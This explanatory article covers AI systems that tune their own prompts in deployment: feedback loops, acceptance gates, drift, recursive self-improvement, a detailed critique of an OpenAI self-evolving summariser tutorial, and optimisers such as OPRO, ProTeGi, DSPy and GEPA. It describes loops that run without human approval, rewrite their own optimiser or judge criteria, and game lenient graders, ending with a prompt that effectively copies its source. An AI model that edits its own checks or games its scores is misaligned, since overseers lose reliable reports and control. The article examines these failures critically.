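# AI systems that tune themselves in deployment: automated prompt optimisation, drift and safeguards

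## What it means for a deployed system to improve itself

Some AI systems keep changing after release. A company deploys an assistant, a second program collects and scores the assistant's results, and a rewritten set of instructions replaces the old one whenever it scores higher. The underlying model does not change. Researchers call such systems self-improving, self-evolving or self-tuning. The goal is decades older than today's language models, but earlier programs had to search through low-level code or numerical settings for a useful change. Most of what steers an assistant today is ordinary prose, which another program can rewrite in seconds.

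### The model and the text around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every possible next piece, and then picks one. A company that deploys the model usually does not change the weights.

Customers rarely use a model on its own. The company places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every conversation. It may also connect the model to tools, which are outside programs such as an order database or a calculator. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. A model that runs in this way, choosing one action after another towards a goal, is an agent.

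Editing the prompt changes what the model does because the prompt is part of the input each time the model calculates what text is likely to come next. For example, a customer might ask a furniture shop's support assistant when a sofa will arrive. If the prompt says "be brief and helpful", the most likely reply may be a plausible but unchecked date. If the prompt also tells the assistant to look up the order first, the most likely output becomes a call to the order database, even though the model's weights have not changed.

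*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold around them. The scaffold has four parts: prompts, memory, tools with their calling formats, and control logic such as routing, which chooses the path a request takes. Behaviour depends on both θ and Σ, so changing Σ alone can alter it a great deal. In the shop, that change might be a new sentence in the prompt, the removal of the refund tool, or a new rule in the software that treats the word "escalate" in a reply as a transfer to a human clerk.

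The editable part of a deployed system is its configuration, which is everything around the model that a person or program can change without training: the prompt, tool descriptions, routing rules, workflow and memory. Ren and colleagues use "configuration" more broadly, to include the model's weights. A customer's messages also influence the model, but only until the chat ends. Ren and colleagues reserve "self-improvement" for changes that last beyond the current task and result from the agent's own operation. They describe changes to the scaffold around the model as typically faster than weight training and easier to undo.

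### The loop in six steps

A self-tuning loop repeats one cycle. In the furniture shop it could go like this.

1. Run. The assistant answers customers for a week under its present configuration, the incumbent.
2. Record. Software saves a trace of each conversation, with every message, tool call and result.
3. Score. Each trace gets a mark on the quality measure, the score that the loop exists to raise. The shop could use customers' star ratings, or the share of cases that close without a human clerk, or marks from a judge, a second language model that compares each reply with written criteria.
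4. Propose. An optimiser, usually a language model too, receives the low-scoring traces along with the current prompt and produces an edited version, the candidate. Many of the bad conversations contain delivery dates with no order lookup behind them, so the candidate includes a sentence that requires the lookup.
5. Test. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same 50 saved questions. The incumbent gets 41 right and the candidate 44.
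6. Replace. The acceptance gate, a rule that compares the two results, lets the candidate through because 44 beats 41. Customers now talk to the new version, and the cycle starts again.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a preprint survey, divides the cycle into four stages: diagnose, propose, evaluate and integrate. *Self-improving agents*, by the software company Arize, lists almost the same six stages as above.

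Working products do not always include every step in this form. In IBM's *ALTK Evolve* framework, software extracts general rules from an agent's traces, rates each one for frequency, impact and confidence, and keeps those that rate well. When a new task begins, it adds the relevant rules to the text the model receives. The memory therefore changes while the system prompt can stay the same, and the software filters individual rules, whereas the shop compares whole versions. IBM reports that the added guidance raised the rate of completed tasks by 8.9 points on App World, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that agents carry out through software interfaces, and by 14.2 points on the hardest tasks. These are the vendor's own figures, and a benchmark gain does not show how the system would perform over months of unattended updates with real customers.

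### Who decides, and whether the optimiser changes

The shop could run this cycle under three quite different arrangements.

In assisted editing, the optimiser drafts the sentence about order lookups, and a manager reads it, looks at the test result, and accepts or rejects the change. The survey *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* places this at level 2 of its five-level scale and classes it as a precursor to self-improvement, because people still validate and apply every substantive change.

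Level 3, "programmatic self-improvement", is an automatic loop with a fixed optimiser. Programs propose, test and install each change, so the new prompt goes live overnight without the manager's involvement, but the optimiser keeps following the instructions its engineers gave it.

An automatic loop can also edit its own optimiser, as a few research systems do. Suppose the shop's optimiser was initially instructed to examine the ten worst conversations each week. The loop rewrites that instruction so that the optimiser first sorts all failures by tool, and the altered optimiser then produces next month's candidates. Level 4 covers this arrangement within a bounded domain, and level 5 covers it across many.

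Both automatic arrangements are unsupervised, meaning that no person decides on individual updates. (This is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which means training on data without labels.) But engineers chose the quality measure, collected the 50 questions and decided which files the loop may edit, and they can switch the whole arrangement off. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) draws a similar line based on the "locus of autonomy", distinguishing self-evolving agents from pipelines in which engineers curate the data and schedule the updates. If the shop adds an approval gate, where a change waits until a person accepts or rejects it, the changes that pass through the gate count as assisted editing.

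Only the loop that edits its own optimiser is recursive in the strict sense, which comes from the "seed AI" idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Many people now use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. The organisers of a 2026 workshop on the subject at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, included agents that rewrite their own prompts. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) gives a definition that requires only that a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and uses the revised version in later work and later improvement. The shop's loop with a fixed optimiser would arguably meet that definition.

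Wen and colleagues apply the stricter standard in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey posted in September 2026 without peer review. They argue that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. The shop's assistant, for example, might climb from 82% to 95% over forty rounds with no change to the optimiser that tunes it. Wen and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that the evidence does not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

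A system that is allowed to edit its optimiser won't necessarily improve it, and it is hard to tell from the loop's record whether it did. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a case in which two versions of a system, A and B, both score zero, and every optimiser gains 0.1 starting from A and 0.8 starting from B. If the earlier optimiser worked on A and the later one on B, the later one looks better by 0.7 solely because of its starting point. The paper proposes a swap test, in which the earlier and later optimisers start from the same version with the same budget and researchers compare the results. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed a better optimiser, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran it from identical starting points on a matched budget. Some of the other 22 may well have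 built better optimisers without reporting the evidence to show it.

### Proof and test scores

In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest version of this idea in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only if it first proves that the rewrite helps.

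A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms are formal statements that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about its environment, and a utility function that assigns a number to future success. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof, until it proves that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs the rewrite. Because the value of leaving the code as it is includes the value of every better rewrite the searcher might still find, a rewrite that passes is the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

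However, the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber traces this limit to Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and he adds that a real machine would also run short of time and memory. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The furniture shop would face a more basic obstacle, because someone would first have to write down axioms from which it follows how customers react to a differently worded apology.

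Today's loops accept changes based on a score instead of a proof. The shop's gate accepted a candidate that got three more answers right out of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A score-based loop can therefore let in changes that only look good, whereas a Gödel machine passes over good changes whose benefit it cannot prove. Both designs can also improve towards the wrong goal. Schmidhuber's proof concerns the utility function, so a badly chosen function would give provable progress towards the wrong thing, just as a badly chosen quality measure does in the shop.

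Chen and colleagues calculate how many changes a score-based loop would accept by chance alone. Suppose that no candidate is really better than the starting version, that each score contains independent random error, and that the gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. The incumbent then always has the highest score so far, so a candidate is accepted only if it beats every earlier score. Counting the starting version's score as the first, the *i*th score is the highest so far with probability 1/*i*. Adding these probabilities for all the candidates gives an average of 2.9 accepted changes from 25 useless candidates and 4.2 from 99.

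The recorded score rises as well. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the average apparent gain after 99 candidates is 2.51 standard deviations of that error. On a 50-question test with a true pass rate of 82%, one standard deviation is a little over 5 points, so the shop's dashboard could show a rise of about 13 points even if the assistant had not improved.

Real loops depart from these assumptions. When candidates answer the same 50 questions, chance affects their scores in much the same way, which tends to shrink the false gain. If their errors matched perfectly, no useless candidate would be accepted. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as a reference point, not a bound.

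### Drift

A useless change that slips through can still do harm, because it alters what the assistant does. Drift is a lasting change in behaviour that builds up over updates and that nobody chose. Suppose the optimiser adds a line in March about acknowledging frustration, another in April about offering a small credit when a customer is upset, and a third in June that widens the meaning of "upset". Each candidate beats its predecessor on the 50 questions. By autumn the assistant gives credits to nearly anyone who complains, although no manager would have approved that policy and no single edit contains it.

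Drift can start with one sensible-looking entry in memory. Arize describes an agent that saves a lesson after a task and scores higher the next time, but the same lesson leads it towards the wrong tool on later tasks. Drift isn't always harmful. For example, an assistant's replies might get a little shorter each month, and customers may like the change.

Programs that edit themselves were prone to drift long before language models. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, generated and tested its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, repeat his 1987 criticism that the program's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned "unproductive heuristic drift" by hand. In an unsupervised loop, the acceptance gate has to do that pruning.

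The gate is reliable only if the scoring stays consistent. If a loop can also rewrite its judge's criteria, scores from different months are no longer comparable, an effect Chen and colleagues call criterion drift. The shop's score could rise from 82% to 95% just because the judge became more lenient, even if every reply to customers stayed the same.

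## A published self-tuning loop, step by step

OpenAI's tutorial *Self-Evolving Agents*, from a joint project with the consulting firm Bain, presents a working loop of this kind, with the code, scoring rules and log of one run. An assistant summarises documents for drug regulators, and a second program rewrites the assistant's prompt whenever a summary fails. The run covers only five sections of one document, but the log gives the scores for every attempt, so readers can check each decision against the code.

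The document is a sample file on the chemistry and manufacture of a hyperpolarised pyruvate injection, which is used in medical scans. Drug companies submit such files to regulators, who expect exact names and quantities. The summariser runs on GPT-5, and its first prompt, v0, is little more than "Given a section of text, produce a summary." The loop edits only this prompt. The loop in another tutorial, OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, can also change tools, routing and validation checks.

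### The four graders and the pass rule

Four graders mark each summary from 0 to 1, and their marks together make up the quality measure.

| Grader | What earns a high mark | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | Repeating, in exactly the same spelling, the chemical names that appear in the section | 0.80 |
| Length | 80 to 120 words for full marks, with the mark falling to zero at 220 words | 0.85 |
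| Text similarity | Closeness to the source section, measured by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them | 0.85 |
| Judge | Keeping the important technical facts, in the opinion of GPT-4.1 | 0.85 |

The length grader has a target of 100 words. By its formula, a summary passes if it has between 65 and 135 words.

The loop accepts a summary if at least three of the four graders (75%) pass it, or if the average of their marks reaches 0.85. OpenAI calls this a "lenient" pass. A summary can get zero from any one grader and still be accepted if it only just passes the other three, which gives an average of about 0.63. But the loop rejects a summary that averages 0.84 if only two graders pass it.

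The judge, GPT-4.1, may have graded empty text instead of the summary. The other three graders read the summary from the field where the loop stores it, but the judge's template refers to a different field. OpenAI's guide to its evaluation service says that field holds text the service generates during a test. The loop doesn't ask the service to generate text, and it turns off the setting that the guide requires for the field. OpenAI doesn't mention the problem. In its sample output, the judge's feedback is that key information is missing, which would fit either a thin summary or an absent one.

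That sample output is also inconsistent with the published graders. It shows a length score of 0.8 as a pass, although the pass mark is 0.85, and the published formula would give the 80-word summary full marks. OpenAI probably changed the graders without rerunning the sample.

### Up to three attempts per section

The loop takes the sections in order. The summariser writes a summary under the current prompt and the graders mark it. If it passes, the loop moves on to the next section with the same prompt.

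If the summary fails, the code turns each failed mark into feedback. This is a stock sentence for three of the graders, for example that the summary left out some chemical names, and the judge's own reasoning for the fourth. The optimiser, another language model, receives the feedback, the current prompt, the section and the failed summary, and writes a new prompt. The new prompt replaces the old one immediately, and the summariser tries the same section again. Each section gets three attempts.

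The furniture shop's gate compared two prompts on the same 50 questions, whereas OpenAI's only checks whether one summary passes. A new prompt goes into use before the graders have scored any of its output. After a third failure, the optimiser writes another prompt, which the loop carries into the next section unscored. This did not happen in the published run, where every section passed by the third attempt. According to OpenAI's overview, engineers will receive an alert when the attempts run out, but the code only prints a line of text.

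The code keeps a version history that records each new prompt's number, time stamp, model name and notes. A separate function can restore an earlier version, but the loop never calls it, so a person would have to. Restoring v2 also deletes v3, v4 and v5 from the list, and the next new prompt is numbered v3 again. A company that later had to show which prompt produced a particular summary would need a separate record.

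### The log, from v0 to v5

The summariser wrote ten summaries in the published run, under six versions of the prompt.

| Section | Prompt | Average mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | v0 | 0.805 | Rejected |
| 7.1 | v1 | 0.720 | Rejected |
| 7.1 | v2 | 0.762 | Accepted |
| 7.2 | v2 | 0.612 | Rejected |
| 7.2 | v3 | 0.915 | Accepted |
| 3.2.P.2.1 | v3 | 0.684 | Rejected |
| 3.2.P.2.1 | v4 | 0.684 | Rejected |
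| 3.2.P.2.1 | v5 | 0.920 | Accepted |
| 3.2.P.2.2 | v5 | 0.737 | Accepted |
| 3.2.P.2.3 | v5 | 0.750 | Accepted |

On section 7.1, the loop rejected v0 with an average of 0.805 and accepted its replacement, v2, with a lower average of 0.762. Three graders must have passed v2's summary, because its average was well below 0.85, and at most two can have passed v0's. The loop ran v0 only on this section.

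The loop ended with v5, which averaged 0.802 over three sections. v0 scored 0.805, but these scores don't show which prompt is better, because v0 summarised only section 7.1 and v5 never summarised it. The same prompt can score very differently on, say, a short section that names two chemicals and a long one that names fifteen. The loop never tests an old prompt on a new section, or a new prompt on an old one. A fair comparison would run both prompts on the same sections, as the paired tests described in a later section do.

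The run also had no held-out set. The optimiser had the text of section 3.2.P.2.1 when it wrote v5, which then scored 0.920 on that section but only 0.737 and 0.750 on the next two, which the optimiser had not seen. The other prompts that passed also scored lower on the following section: v2 fell from 0.762 to 0.612, and v3 from 0.915 to 0.684. Each prompt may have fitted the section it came from better than the document as a whole, or the later sections may have been harder. This run is not enough to tell which explanation is right, particularly with one summary per prompt and section, since a language model can give a different summary each time. OpenAI's file contains dozens more sections that the run did not use, and some could have served as a held-out set.

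OpenAI concludes from the log that the self-evolving prompt "worked". The log supports the narrower claim that rewriting the prompt eventually produced a passing summary for each of the three sections where the first attempt failed.

### Which prompt the loop keeps

OpenAI explains that when the run ends, the loop restores the prompt version with the highest cumulative score, which is the sum of all its marks across the sections it handled.

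Summing the scores favours whichever version has run most often, because each summary can add up to 4 points, one from each grader, and can never subtract any. v5 collected 9.630 points from three summaries, v3 collected 6.396 from two, and v0 collected 3.218 from one, where even a perfect summary would have earned only 4. Rewarding a prompt that has lasted makes some sense, because a prompt stays in use for as long as its summaries pass. But over a longer run, the number of summaries would outweigh differences in quality. A prompt that averaged 0.70 per grader over 40 sections would have 112 points, while a newer one that averaged 0.95 over three sections would have 11.4.

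Ranking by average would remove this bias, but in the published run it would have put v0 first based on a single section.

When the run ends, the code restores whichever prompt passed most recently, however low its score. It then looks up the version with the highest cumulative score, but only prints the result. The log reflects this rule, listing v5 as the best passing prompt with its latest average, 0.750, although v5 had scored 0.920 two sections earlier. The rule in OpenAI's explanation, which uses the cumulative score, also picks v5 in this run. But if a v6 had narrowly passed the fifth section with an average of 0.63, the code would have kept v6, while OpenAI's stated rule would have kept v5.

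### From "produce a summary" to a ban on summarising

v5 is several hundred words long. It still describes the model as a summarisation assistant, but it forbids the model to paraphrase, summarise, interpret, merge, reorder or omit anything. It requires the headings, lists and numbering of the source in their original order, and it demands an output "identical in informational content and structure to the input". It also asks for that output to be concise. A model that followed v5 strictly would copy out the section.

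Much of this comes from the instruction that OpenAI's engineers wrote for the optimiser, which stays the same in every round. Whatever the reason for a failure, the instruction calls for a new prompt that is "significantly improved and more specific than the original". The new prompt must also require concise summaries that preserve all explicit information "without paraphrasing or omission". Each round applies this instruction to the previous round's output. The optimiser has no way to identify a prompt as already too strict, because the instruction always calls for a more specific one. The log does not include the wording of v1 to v4, so it is unclear when the ban first appeared.

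The graders for exact chemical names, similarity to the source and the judge's criteria also reward staying close to the original text. Only the length grader works against this, and its effect is weak for two reasons. Its feedback to the optimiser is that the length "deviates too much from the expected length", with no mention of 100 words or of whether the summary was too long or too short. And a summary needs to pass only three of the four graders, so one that is far too long can still pass.

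A full copy of a long section would probably score 1 for chemical names, 1 for similarity, 1 from a working judge and 0 for length, for a total of 3.000 and an average of 0.750. On the last section, v5 received the same total and average. The log does not break the score down by grader, so other combinations could have produced that total. Even so, the loop would accept a copy of the source as a summary, and its final prompt includes an instruction to produce such a copy.

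It is harder to tell how much the fixed instruction and the graders each contributed to the copying. OpenAI prints a second prompt produced with the same instruction, and it also bans paraphrase and contextual summary. But another run with that instruction ended with a mild prompt that lets the model leave out unnecessary details. That run stopped at v2 and began from a prompt that already asked for a concise summary. Using a different optimiser with the same graders, OpenAI got a prompt for very short summaries. The graders alone do not seem to make copying inevitable, though each result comes from a single run.

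### Two variants

In the first variant, the loop chooses a model as well as a prompt. After a failure, the optimiser writes a new prompt, and both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini use it to produce a summary. The loop picks the model with the higher average score and adopts the new prompt only if that model's summary passes all four graders. This check is much stricter than the basic loop's, and the loop runs it before installing the new prompt.

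In the log for this variant, v2 failed on section 3.2.P.2.2. The new prompt then averaged 0.353 with GPT-5 and 0.467 with GPT-5 mini, so the loop kept v2 and tried again. On the second attempt, the code printed a warning that it had given up waiting for the grading service, then recorded a pass for v2 on the same section. This probably happened because the code calculates the share of passes from whatever marks have arrived, without checking that there are four, so a single passing mark would count as 100%. The log does not show the marks for that attempt, so this is a guess, but nothing in the code would prevent it.

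The second variant replaces the basic optimiser with GEPA, a published method described in the next section, which keeps a pool of candidate prompts and revises them after reflecting in writing on their results. OpenAI reports that this method trained candidates on one dataset, validated them on another, and produced "a more robust, generalized prompt". But the code loads every section as training data and uses the first tenth of the same list for validation, so every validation case is also a training case.

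In the published run that tenth came to three sections. The starting prompt averaged 0.218 on them and the best candidate averaged 0.235, which means its summaries earned, on average, less than 1 point out of a possible 4. Even a tiny gain could admit a prompt to the pool. In the log, one candidate got in by scoring 0.659 against 0.657 on a small sample, then did worse on the validation sections than a candidate already in the pool.

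These scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier run, in which the same starting prompt scored 0.805 on section 7.1 alone. If OpenAI used the same file in the same order, section 7.1 was one of the three validation sections, and with a combined score of 0.655 for all three, the prompt cannot have scored 0.805 on it again. Something other than the prompt's wording must have differed between the runs, such as the graders or the way the loop called the model. OpenAI does not comment on the gap.

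GEPA's prompt specifies one paragraph of 45 to 70 words, ideally about 60. A 60-word summary scores 0.8 on the length grader and fails. The optimiser had received the same vague feedback about length as in the basic loop, and it seems to have underestimated the required length. The prompt also lists study numbers, batch codes and the name of a pharmacy department in San Francisco, which are specific to this document and would be of little use for summarising a file on another drug.

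### OpenAI's own caveats

OpenAI describes the example as simplified. The loop reads from a fixed file instead of live requests, and it prints messages where a company would need proper monitoring. For real use, OpenAI recommends guardrails on the optimisation, an alert to a person when one of them triggers, and human approval of new prompts. It says the ability to roll back is important because optimisation does not always succeed, and that the result depends heavily on the quality of the graders. It also acknowledges that the basic loop, which tests one section at a time, risked overfitting to the latest feedback, and it advises regular checks on blind datasets.

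The published code contains none of these protections apart from the restore function, and the sketch for continuous operation leaves them out too. Every 24 hours a program looks for new documents and, if it finds any, starts the loop again. Each start clears the accumulated scores, so results from earlier days don't affect which prompt the loop keeps. Nobody reviews the new prompt before the next day's documents arrive.

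The services the loop depends on are also temporary. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI plans to make the evaluation service that runs the graders read-only on 31 October 2026 and close it on 30 November, and it points users to Promptfoo, another testing tool. OpenAI also plans to retire both models, GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A company that had built on this loop would have to move its graders and replace both the summariser and the judge. Its old scores would no longer be comparable with new ones, and any prompt tuned on GPT-5 would need retesting on the replacement model.

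## How an optimiser writes new prompts

The optimiser in OpenAI's basic loop received one failed summary at a time and wrote one new prompt in response. Since 2022, researchers have published more systematic methods that differ in how many candidate prompts they write, what the optimiser reads first, and how they allocate a limited number of test runs.

### The search problem

The aim is to find the prompt with the highest expected score:

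`p* = argmax_p E[ f(M(p, x), a) ]`

Here x is an input, such as a customer's question, and M(p, x) is the model's output when it receives prompt p followed by x. The quality measure f compares that output with a, the correct answer or whatever else the scorer needs. E is the average over all the inputs the system might receive, and argmax picks the prompt with the highest average. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) stated the problem in essentially this form.

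Nobody can compute E, because most of the inputs have not arrived yet, so a loop uses the average score on a sample of saved cases instead. The loop also cannot calculate which change to a prompt would raise the score. Engineers training a neural network can use calculus to work out how a small change to each weight would affect the error, but words do not change in small increments, and a company that rents a model over the internet cannot see its internal calculations. The loop can only try a prompt and measure its score.

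Each run costs money, and testing 20 candidates on 50 cases takes 1,000 runs. Using only five cases cuts that to 100, but then a single lucky answer raises a candidate's score by 20 percentage points.

### Generate and select

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method from Zhou and colleagues, gives a language model a few input-output pairs and asks what instruction would produce them. If the inputs are "chair" and "shelf" and the outputs are "chairs" and "shelves", the model might propose "Write the plural." The software scores many such proposals on a small random subset of the training cases, drops the weak ones, and tests the rest further.

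Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 short language tasks with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. APE's instructions scored 0.810 on an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of results, compared with 0.749 for instructions written by people. In an optional extra stage, a model reworded the best instructions and the software tested the new versions. The pool improved overall, but the top score hardly changed, so they left this stage out by default. It may have added little because the model had no information about the errors that the good instructions still produced.

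### Showing the optimiser past scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method in which the optimiser works from a history of earlier instructions. In each round, it receives the 20 best instructions so far, listed from lowest to highest score, along with three sample problems. It writes eight new instructions, which the software scores and adds to the history. The optimiser must infer what the high-scoring instructions have in common.

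On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model answered 71.8% of the test questions correctly with the well-known prompt "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with OPRO's best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". This comparison slightly overstates OPRO's advantage, because Yang and colleagues list whichever instruction did best on the test set for each pair of models. The gain also depended on the models. When another Google model, text-bison, answered the questions, the best optimised instruction scored 68.5% and the best human-written one scored 65.6%. The best instruction that GPT-4 wrote for text-bison scored only 62.7%.

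### Written criticism as a "gradient"

A few months before OPRO, Microsoft researchers introduced a different approach, in which the optimiser works from a written diagnosis of the prompt's mistakes. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes their method, ProTeGi. It runs the current prompt on 64 cases and collects the errors in groups of four. For each group, a language model writes four possible explanations of what is wrong with the prompt. The model then edits the prompt to fix each fault and writes two paraphrases of each edited version. The software keeps four of the resulting candidates, of which there can be up to 32, for the next round. This selection step is the "beam search" of the title.

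ProTeGi has several ways to decide which candidates deserve more tests. One of them, a rule called UCB, gives the next test to the prompt with the highest value of

`Q(p) + c × √(log t / N(p))`

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of cases it has faced, t counts the tests so far, and c sets how much uncertainty matters. The second term shrinks as a prompt faces more cases. A prompt that averages 0.75 on four cases can therefore get the next test ahead of one that averages 0.80 on forty.

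Across four classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average and on an APE-style search by 3.9%. The researchers reported the best test score among the final four prompts, so the 15.3% gain is somewhat larger than a user would get if they had to pick one prompt in advance.

The word "gradient" is a metaphor for a written criticism of the prompt. Unlike a calculated gradient, which has a size as well as a direction, a written criticism does not specify how much of the prompt to change, and it can be mistaken. Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how large each edit should be and left other options to future work.

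Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the metaphor to systems with several steps. Suppose that one model call answers a customer and a second call, the judge, marks the answer. TextGrad works backwards through these calls:

1. A model reads the answer and the judge's verdict, and writes how the answer should improve.
2. A model reads the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and writes how the prompt should improve.
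3. A model reads the prompt and the criticism of the prompt, and writes a new prompt.

In a longer chain, step 2 repeats for every link, so criticism of the final output becomes advice for each earlier component. If a component feeds several others, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them. In one example, the original prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the new one told the model to list each item with its quantity before adding up the quantities. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

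### Choosing instructions and examples together

A prompt can also contain solved examples, called demonstrations. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) presented a programming framework for automatically tuning both instructions and demonstrations. A developer describes a chain of model calls, or modules, and supplies a quality measure. DSPy then "compiles" the program by searching for the instructions and demonstrations that score best. To obtain demonstrations, it runs the program on training inputs and saves the steps from runs that pass the measure. The shop could collect examples this way from conversations its assistant had already handled well.

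MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, does all its writing at the start. It generates a set of instructions and a set of demonstration bundles for each module, then searches for the best combination. With 18 of each, one module has 324 possible settings and a two-module program has 104,976, far too many to test, so a statistical model guides the search. The model starts by rating all settings equally. After each trial, it raises its estimate for the settings that appeared in high-scoring combinations and lowers it for the others. At the end, MIPRO tests the most promising combinations on a validation set. Its successor, MIPROv2, became a standard baseline for later work. However, the search can only combine texts that already exist. If none of the 18 instructions mentions looking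 up the order before giving a delivery date, the search cannot add that step.

### GEPA

GEPA is the optimiser in the second variant of OpenAI's tutorial. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined written criticism with a pool of candidates that keeps growing during the search. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. The procedure, without an optional merging step, goes like this:

```
split the tuning cases into a feedback set F and a selection set S
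pool = [starting system]
score the starting system on every case in S

while test runs remain:
    parent = choose from pool by Pareto selection
    part   = next component of the system, in rotation
    batch  = 3 random cases from F
    run parent on batch; save traces, scores and written feedback
    new_prompt = reflection model reads part's current prompt,
                 the traces, the scores and the feedback,
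                 and writes a replacement
    child  = copy of parent with new_prompt in that part
    run child on the same batch
    if child's average on batch > parent's average on batch:
        add child to pool
        score child on every case in S

return the system in pool with the highest average on S
```

The reflection model is a language model that looks in the traces for the causes of success and failure. Besides a score, it receives feedback, which can include the compiler's error message when a program fails to compile, or a list of the documents that the system failed to find in a search task.

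GEPA never shows the reflection model the cases in S and uses them only to choose which systems become parents and which one to return. To enter the pool, a child only has to beat its parent by any margin on three cases. This rule lets in many candidates that won by chance, but the larger selection set determines the final choice.

The reflection model's standard instruction is also to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt. This may explain why the GEPA prompt in OpenAI's tutorial contained so many details from a single document.

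### Pareto selection with three cases

GEPA chooses a parent from the systems that score best on at least one case. Agrawal and colleagues found that always taking the system with the highest average tends to leave the search refining one approach until the budget runs out. Suppose that the shop's selection set had only three cases and the pool held four prompts.

| Prompt | Delivery date | Refund | Assembly | Average | Chance of becoming parent |
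|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 2/3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 |

GEPA finds the highest score in each column. A and C tie for the top score on delivery dates, A scores highest on refunds, and B scores highest on assembly. GEPA then removes C because A dominates it, meaning that A is at least as good on every case and better on one. Of the remaining prompts, A leads on two cases and B on one, so A is twice as likely to become the next parent.

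The optimiser keeps B despite its low average because B contains knowledge about assembly that A lacks. A later rewrite of B might preserve that knowledge and improve the rest.

D has the best average, so GEPA would return it if the search ended now, but it can't become a parent because it leads on no case. With hundreds of cases and right-or-wrong scores, a prompt that does well overall would tie for first on many cases, so this exclusion matters mainly for small sets with finely graded scores. A lucky answer can also make a weak prompt lead on a case.

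Agrawal and colleagues compared the selection rules on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts. Always choosing the candidate with the highest average raised the score by 6.1 points, and a ProTeGi-style beam of four raised it by 5.1.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

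The main experiment also included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt the same case several times and adjusts the weights so that attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B, out of 100:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
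| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (finding evidence about a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed maths problems) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of six benchmarks, all but AIME-2025. MIPROv2 scored lower than the starting prompt on three of the six, so even a well-established optimiser can make a system worse.

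Two of the paper's main claims describe the best cases. Agrawal and colleagues write that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by over 10%, but the average gap is about 7 points here and 6.5 with GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model on which they repeated the comparison without GRPO. They also write that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That ratio comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, while GRPO used 24,000. But there was no way to tell at that point that no later prompt would score higher, so GEPA's search continued to 3,593 runs. That is about a seventh of GRPO's total, and over all six benchmarks GEPA used about a sixth.

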